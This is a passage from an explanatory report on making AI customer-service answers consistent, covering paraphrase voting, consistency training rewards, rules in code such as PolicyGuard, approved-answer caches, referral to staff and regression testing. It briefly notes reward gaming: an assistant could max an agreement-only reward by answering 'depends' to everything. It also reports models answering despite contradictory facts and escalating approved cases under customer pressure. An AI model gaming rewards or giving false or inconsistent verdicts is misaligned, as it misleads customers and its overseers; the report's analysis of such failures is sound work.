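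Faghih and colleagues report majority results across wordings for 13 models. The majority's accuracy ranged from 4.7 points below to 3.8 points above accuracy on the benchmark's original wording. But a shop's customers don't write in a benchmark's original wording, so average accuracy across wordings is the better baseline. Against that baseline, the majority was 2 to 5 points more accurate for every model on GSM8K. On SimpleQA, where the models often didn't know the facts, it was at most one point more accurate and usually slightly less accurate. These figures may understate the benefit, because the researchers took the majority of the grades, which counts all wrong answers as votes for the same answer.

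They also tested self-paraphrasing, a remedy that needs less computation. The model writes several versions of the question, then gives one answer with all of them in view. The table shows results for four of the seven models on a subset of SimpleQA.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | Correct, as a share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9.2% → 12.3% | 39.5% → 68.2% | 51.3% → 19.4% | 19% → 15% |
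| GPT-4.1 | 39.4% → 41.8% | 50.0% → 50.2% | 10.6% → 8.0% | 44% → 45% |
| GPT-4o | 20.9% → 18.4% | 25.5% → 18.9% | 53.6% → 62.7% | 45% → 49% |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.7% → 4.0% | 48.3% → 76.3% | 49.0% → 19.7% | 5% → 5% |

Faghih and colleagues count this as an improvement for six of the seven models, because those models gave more correct answers. The same six also gave more incorrect answers, and in several cases that increase was far larger. Much of the change comes from models attempting questions they had previously declined. In the shop, that could mean replacing "Please ask our staff" with a false promise of a refund. The experiment measured only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether customers who phrase a question differently would get the same answer more often afterwards.

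### Training a model to agree with itself

Voting requires extra computation for every answer, while training requires most of it before the model is used. The simplest version is fine-tuning, in which developers continue training the model on many wordings of each question, all paired with the same correct reply. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and the training makes high-scoring ones more likely. Faghih and colleagues cite two papers from 2025 that aim to make answers more consistent. Choi's *RoParQ* deals with paraphrased multiple-choice questions, and Raj and colleagues propose a method called chain of guidance.

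A group-similarity reward scores each answer by how well it matches the model's answers to other wordings of the same question. For the jacket question, suppose the reward is the share of answers to the other two wordings that give the same verdict. Before training, a "no refund" answer to the bad wording gets an average reward of 0.95, since the other two wordings get that verdict 95% of the time. A "refund" answer gets 0.05. Training therefore pushes answers to the bad wording towards the right verdict, without anyone having to give the model the rule.

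But the reward depends only on agreement. Suppose the assistant has a shared misconception, and is right with probability 0.05 on two wordings and 0.65 on the third. The rewards for the third wording are now reversed, with 0.05 for the right verdict and 0.95 for the wrong one. If training succeeds completely, the assistant becomes perfectly consistent and its accuracy falls from 25% to zero. The objection that consistency training can entrench an error is therefore correct when the reward is based on agreement alone. An assistant could also earn the maximum reward by answering "depends" to everything.

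Adding a reward for correctness changes the direction of training.

| Reward for an answer to the third wording | Right verdict | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement only | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Agreement plus 0.5 if correct | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| Agreement plus 1 if correct | 1.05 | 0.95 |

The reward for agreement is at most 1, so if the reward for correctness is above 1, a right answer always gets a higher total reward than a wrong one. A smaller correctness reward may not be enough, as the middle row shows. The calculation gives only the direction in which training pushes the model. How far a real model moves also depends on the training method and the data.

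Even a large correctness reward can't reinforce the right answer if the model never gives it. An assistant that promised a refund for the sale jacket in every run would earn the same reward each time, so reinforcement learning from its own answers couldn't correct it. The developers would have to fine-tune it on correct answers or put the rule in the prompt.

Correctness rewards are unusually easy to set up for fixed policy questions, because once someone has worked out the verdict for one wording, every valid paraphrase has the same verdict. Adding a reward for agreement then does little to make verdicts more consistent, since correct answers already agree. It could still help with details that the answer key doesn't cover, such as whether every customer is told about the exchange.

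Training a model for correctness may not make its remaining errors easier to find. Althoubi cites work by Saha and colleagues (2026) in which reinforcement learning with checkable answers reduced the variety of a model's reasoning. If the same happens in a customer-service model, it may make fewer errors but be more likely to repeat them on every run.

Training can also make the model give the same answer to questions that need different ones. If the paraphrases of a refund question include "Can I send it back?", which could also mean an exchange, rewarding agreement trains the model to ignore the difference. The training data should therefore include nearly identical questions with different correct verdicts, such as one about a sale jacket and one about a full-price jacket, both delivered 12 days ago. The auditor should test the model on wordings and questions that the developers left out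 of training.

An assistant that looks up documents needs more care, because different wordings of a question can lead it to different pages. If one wording retrieves last year's returns rule, a verdict that differs from the rest may be a correct reading of the wrong page. Rewarding agreement would teach the model to give the usual verdict regardless of the rule on the page, and it might keep doing so after the shop drops its sale exception. To check for this, the auditor can change the rule in a test copy of the returns page and see whether the verdict changes too.

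## Reducing variation in the service: encoded rules, approved answers and referral

A shop can also leave the model unchanged and give it less to decide. Ordinary code can apply the returns rule, staff can write answers in advance, and the assistant can pass doubtful cases to a person. These methods work even with a rented model that the shop can't retrain.

### The jacket question with the rule in code

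Suppose the shop splits the work between the model and code. The model reads "My sale jacket came 12 days ago. Can I get my money back?" and fills in a form: the item was on sale, it arrived 12 days ago, and the customer wants their money back. The model can also enter "unknown". Code then looks up the result for those entries.

| Facts on the form | Result |
|---|---|
| More than 30 days since delivery | No refund and no exchange |
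| 30 days or fewer, sale item | No refund, exchange within the remaining days |
| 30 days or fewer, full price | Refund |
| Anything else | Ask for the missing fact |

For the jacket, the code returns "no refund, exchange within 18 days", and the model puts this into a sentence.

The middle step has no noise, because the code gives the same verdict for the same form on every run and in every channel that uses the code, however the customer phrased the question. A customer who asks "Are you sure?" can change the verdict only if the question leads the model to change the form.

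The remaining variation comes from the steps before and after the code runs. The model may overlook the word "sale", or take the delivery date from an earlier message about another parcel. It may pick the wrong rule, for instance when a customer mentions a broken zip and the law on faulty goods applies. It may also word the reply so badly that it contradicts the code's result. A fixed template for the key sentence would prevent this last error.

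If the model misreads the sale status in 1% of messages with the two good wordings and 10% with the bad one, the average error rate is 4%. Conflicting verdicts then occur in 7.7% of pairs of customers, compared with 37.5% when the model decided everything itself. But a mistake in the code affects every customer it applies to. If a programmer types 14 days instead of 30, all customers between day 15 and day 30 are wrongly refused.

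### PolicyGuard

The most detailed test of this design on a company's own policies is PolicyGuard, which Malik and colleagues built at Fujitsu to check non-disclosure agreements against one company's guidelines. A language model rewrites each guideline as an explicit rule about what counts as a violation, then turns the rule into a logical formula. One rule flags a contract that treats spoken information as confidential without requiring written confirmation. Each part of the formula has its own true-or-false question, such as whether the definition covers spoken information.

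When a contract arrives, the model answers these questions from the relevant clauses and cites its evidence. A logic solver combines the answers and decides whether the contract complies. Before using each rule, the researchers tested it on a passage rewritten to violate it, and had a model repair any rule that missed the violation. This test can't reveal whether a rule also flags passages that comply.

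The evaluation applied 95 guidelines to each of five contracts, for a total of 475 decisions. The company's staff had produced or verified the right answers. The table shows results over ten runs with GPT-4.1 at temperature zero, with pass^10 in the last column.

| Method | Right in a single run | Right in all ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting with the original guideline | 76.1% | 69.1% |
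| Direct prompting with the guideline and the rewritten rule | 84.4% | 79.3% |
| PolicyGuard | 93.4% | 92.1% |

The middle row suggests that about half of the gain in single-run accuracy came from stating the rule more explicitly, which any shop can do without a solver.

PolicyGuard made the same decision in all ten runs for 97.0% of the pairs. That decision was right for 92.1% of all pairs, so it was wrong for the remaining 4.9%. These repeated mistakes make up about three-quarters of the errors in a typical run, so rerunning the system would reveal few of its mistakes.

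About 86.5% of the pairs were compliant, so a program that always answered "compliant" would have been more accurate than direct prompting in both columns. F1 for violations is a better measure, which combines the share of flags that were right with the share of violations found. PolicyGuard scored 73.7%, and four ways of prompting the model directly scored 42% to 43%. On one contract, though, fewer than half of PolicyGuard's flags were right.

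Newer models may narrow the gap. On 40 guidelines and four contracts, Claude Opus 4.6 was right 85.0% of the time when it worked from the original text in Anthropic's Cowork tool, while PolicyGuard was right 87.1% of the time with the older Claude Sonnet 4.5. PolicyGuard's design also lets people repair one part of a rule at a time. For example, one question was whether information had to be marked confidential "at the time of disclosure", a condition nobody had intended, and reviewers fixed that question without changing the rest of the rule.

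### Reading the facts and writing the code

*Reasoners or Translators?* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, 2026) tested the same division of labour on US tax statutes that people had already translated into code. It compared models that answered from the text of the statutes with the same models when they only translated each case's facts for the coded rules. In calculating the tax owed, GPT-5.2 improved from 73% to 88% with the coded rules, while GPT-5.1 gained only one point.

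The difference was larger after the researchers changed the numbers in both the rules and the cases. On yes/no questions that required arithmetic, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 98% to 73% when it answered directly, but stayed at 95% with the coded rules. The researchers suspect that models had memorised parts of the published test. The changed version may also have been harder because it used wrong amounts within 1% to 5% of the right one. Similarly, after a shop changes its returns period, a model answering directly may fall back on the old number.

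The models did worse with the coded rules on questions about concepts, such as who counts as a dependant, averaging 79% with the rules and 89% without them. This suggests encoding deadlines and sale exceptions but letting staff decide whether a parcel was "delivered" when a neighbour took it in.

The Digital Benefits Network's *AI-Powered Rules as Code*, published by Georgetown University in 2025, tested whether GPT-4o could help turn the rules for American food and health benefits into code. When the model filled in a template of rules from memory, it got none of the income and asset limits right, but all of the citizenship and work requirements, which vary less between states. Supplying the policy documents largely fixed these errors. Without a template, the output depended heavily on how the researchers phrased the request. When GPT-4o wrote the code for determining eligibility, the best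 of three prompting methods produced only partly correct output.

Those experiments are from 2024 and early 2025, and newer systems do much better when they include checks on their output. In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and Wei (2026) turned tax forms into programs. The best model alone was 66% accurate. When the researchers added checks on each cell of the form and used human-written tax returns to repair errors, the programs were right on all 51 returns held back for testing. With only 51 test returns, the error rate on similar returns could still be as high as about 6%. The method also needs worked examples with known answers, which a shop would have to write for its own rule.

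Governments have used encoded rules for some years. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) lists projects in New Zealand, Denmark, France and New South Wales, but notes that most of this work is still at the pilot stage.

### Approved answers

Staff can write and check an answer to each common question instead of encoding the rule, and software can match incoming questions to the stored ones. Everyone matched to the same entry reads the same text. The risk is then that the software matches questions incorrectly. It usually compares embeddings and accepts any pair above a similarity threshold.

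*Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) explains why no similarity threshold is fully safe. Adding a condition to a question can change the right answer while barely changing the similarity score. For example, "Can I return a jacket after 12 days?" may match "Can I return a sale jacket after 12 days?" If that match passes the threshold, every customer who asks the second question is wrongly promised a refund.

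A lower threshold lets the store answer more questions but typically with more wrong matches. Baral, Ralev and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Operational Gap in Semantic Caching*, tested matching models for Redis, a company that sells this kind of store. They averaged precision, the share of matches that were right, as the share of questions answered from the store rose from none to all. The best model scored 0.445, and a perfect one would have scored about 0.81. The test counted only one stored question as the right match, so the true figure may be higher. Models that did best in the usual offline tests were often the worst at a fixed threshold, so a shop needs to test at the threshold it will use.

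A language model that reads both questions can check borderline matches. Singh, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* that Claude Opus 4.5 agreed with people on 99 of 100 such pairs. Their system at Apple runs the check after the first customer has had a reply, and uses approved matches for later customers. In simulations, this multiplied the share of requests served with approved answers by up to 3.9. However, the simulations assumed that the model's checks were always right. In practice, a wrongly approved answer would be repeated until the entry expired or someone removed it.

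Caching the model's own past replies takes less work than writing approved answers, but it also preserves the model's errors. In one such test, *Many Steps into One* (2026) found that 62% to 92% of the answers served from the cache were wrong, in line with the model's poor accuracy on live questions. Removing the cache's safety margin let it answer about 85% of questions, but out-of-date answers rose to between 1% and 5.4%. *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* (2026) shows that a threshold set on early questions can exceed its error limit as the mix of questions changes. The shop should therefore link every approved answer to a version of the rule, and withdraw the answer when that version expires.

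### One source for every channel

No experiment covered here measured conflicting verdicts before and after a company moved all its channels to one document, but the indirect evidence is good. In *CIVI*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) gave ten models with web search 4,097 questions about government services in three countries, and traced 72.1% of the failures to retrieval rather than to gaps in the models' knowledge.

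The models also differed in how often they searched, from 13.5% of questions to 99.8%. A single returns page therefore helps only if the software makes every channel use it. The Georgetown team found state benefit rules scattered across PDFs and websites, and recommended publishing each policy in full on one page with its effective date. But if that page is out of date, every channel will be wrong, and customers won't see the kind of disagreement that Moffatt found between Air Canada's chatbot and its web page.

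### Asking for a missing fact

If a customer doesn't mention the sale, the service should ask about it. Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Solving versus Verifying*, tested whether six models noticed faulty facts in tax cases. The four most accurate models usually declined to answer when a necessary number was missing. But when a case included a contradiction, such as a couple who filed both jointly and separately, these models gave the original answer without warning 63% to 76% of the time.

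A second call to the same model, only to check the facts, caught 75% to 83% of those contradictions. Declining to answer the flagged cases lowered accuracy on sound cases by at most 5.1 percentage points. The shop could use the same check when a customer describes a jacket as full price in one message and as a sale item in the next.

The experiment did not test whether people reply to a clarifying question and then get the right verdict. Asking can go badly. *Towards Proactive Information Probing* (2026) examined the 100 lowest-rated conversations with customer-service bots that ask for information. In 44% the bot had missed key facts or what the user wanted, and in 17% it kept repeating a question the user had refused to answer. Asking too little is also a risk, since *Due Process on Hold* (2026) warns that simplifying benefits calculators may make them easier to use but less accurate. Encoded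 rules help because the code can work out whether a missing fact would change the result. If the jacket came 40 days ago, the assistant doesn't need to ask about the sale.

### Referral when answers disagree

An assistant can answer a question twice and refer it to staff if the answers differ. Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, tried this with GPT-5 on 100 tax calculations. Single answers were right in 76 cases and wrong in 24. Accepting an answer only when both attempts matched reduced the wrong answers to 9 and the right ones to 73, and the other 18 cases went to a human expert.

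This method works less well on yes/no questions, because two wrong answers to the same question always match. The table shows it applied to the website chat and the three wordings of the jacket question, one of which usually fails.

| When the assistant answers | Right | Wrong | Referred to staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always, after one run | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| If two runs of the customer's wording agree | 64% | 14% | 22% |
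| If the customer's wording and one of the other two agree | 52% | 2% | 46% |

Comparing different wordings catches nearly all the errors, but staff then have to handle almost half of the questions. The shop would do better to fix the bad wording first.

Whether extra referrals are worthwhile depends on what errors cost. Jurayj and colleagues counted each referral as costing $270, the average cost of filing an American tax return, and estimated the penalties or overpayments from each error. Given hand-coded statutes and solved examples, GPT-5 made nine errors and five referrals with single attempts, at an average cost of $15.78 per case. Requiring two attempts to match reduced the errors to six but raised the average cost to $29.28. Five more referrals accounted for the whole increase, so the three errors avoided had apparently cost nothing.

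### Checking every change

Any of these systems can get worse after an update. To catch this, the shop can keep a fixed set of questions with known verdicts and rerun it after every change to the model, instructions, documents or code. It also needs to rerun the set on a schedule, because suppliers can change a service without changing its name.

Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) report such a change in *Confidently Wrong*. They work for Aethis, which sells a rule engine, so they have an interest in showing that models are unstable. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got seven of 68 questions about an invented spacecraft law wrong, and it failed on those seven in all 70 reruns. In April, under the same model name, it got about one wrong. After 70 failures in a row, chance is very unlikely to explain the improvement. A later change could make the answers worse.

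Instructions to the model need the same testing. When the researchers rewrote the prompt to stop the model from rejecting eligible cases, false rejections fell from seven to four, but 20 false approvals appeared and accuracy dropped from 90% to 65%.

The release threshold should reflect harm as well as accuracy. Suppose a false promise of a refund costs the shop $20 and a false refusal costs a customer $100. A version with 4% false promises and no false refusals causes an average of $0.80 of harm per question. A version with 1% of each is more accurate, at 98% instead of 96%, but causes an average of $1.20 of harm. If staff correct each failed answer individually, the service will score better on the fixed questions than on others, so the auditor should keep a second set that the developers never see.

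*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a formal version of these controls for AI agents at banks and similar firms. A profile would apply to one deployed system, identified by its model version, configuration, tools and hosting. It would state minimum standards, an expiry date and the changes that would invalidate it. Failing a safety minimum would block the profile, however good the system's average performance. The proposal is a working draft and mainly concerns systems that take actions, but a shop could use the same format for its assistant. The record of each reply would then also include the extracted facts and the version of the rule or approved answer.

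In the European Union, Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. The high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, but not a shop's returns assistant. A chatbot that only explains benefit rules may also fall outside it. The article sets no maximum rate of conflicting verdicts. The Act originally applied these duties from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay them until as late as December 2027, so agencies need to check which date is in force.

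### The case against maximum uniformity

In their 2021 book, Kahneman and colleagues accept that reducing noise can cost more than it saves, and that rigid rules can be easier to exploit and slower to adapt when values change. For a returns policy, the most serious objection is that a rule can be wrong for an unusual case. Suppose a customer bought a sale jacket for her father, who died before he could wear it. A manager might well give her a refund, but she won't get one if the decision is made by code.

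Letting staff make exceptions on written grounds is a better answer to this problem than random variation, which would give refunds to some bereaved customers and refuse others by chance. In one PolicyGuard case, a rule correctly flagged a clause, but the lawyers decided that the contract needed no action. They recorded an exception and left the rule unchanged for later contracts.

Exceptions can bring back unwanted variation if they go mostly to people who push. In the customer-service tests by Deng and colleagues, assistants wrongly passed approved cases to a manager far more often when customers wanted reasons. A shop that allows exceptions therefore has to audit them too, by giving several managers the same written cases and comparing their decisions.
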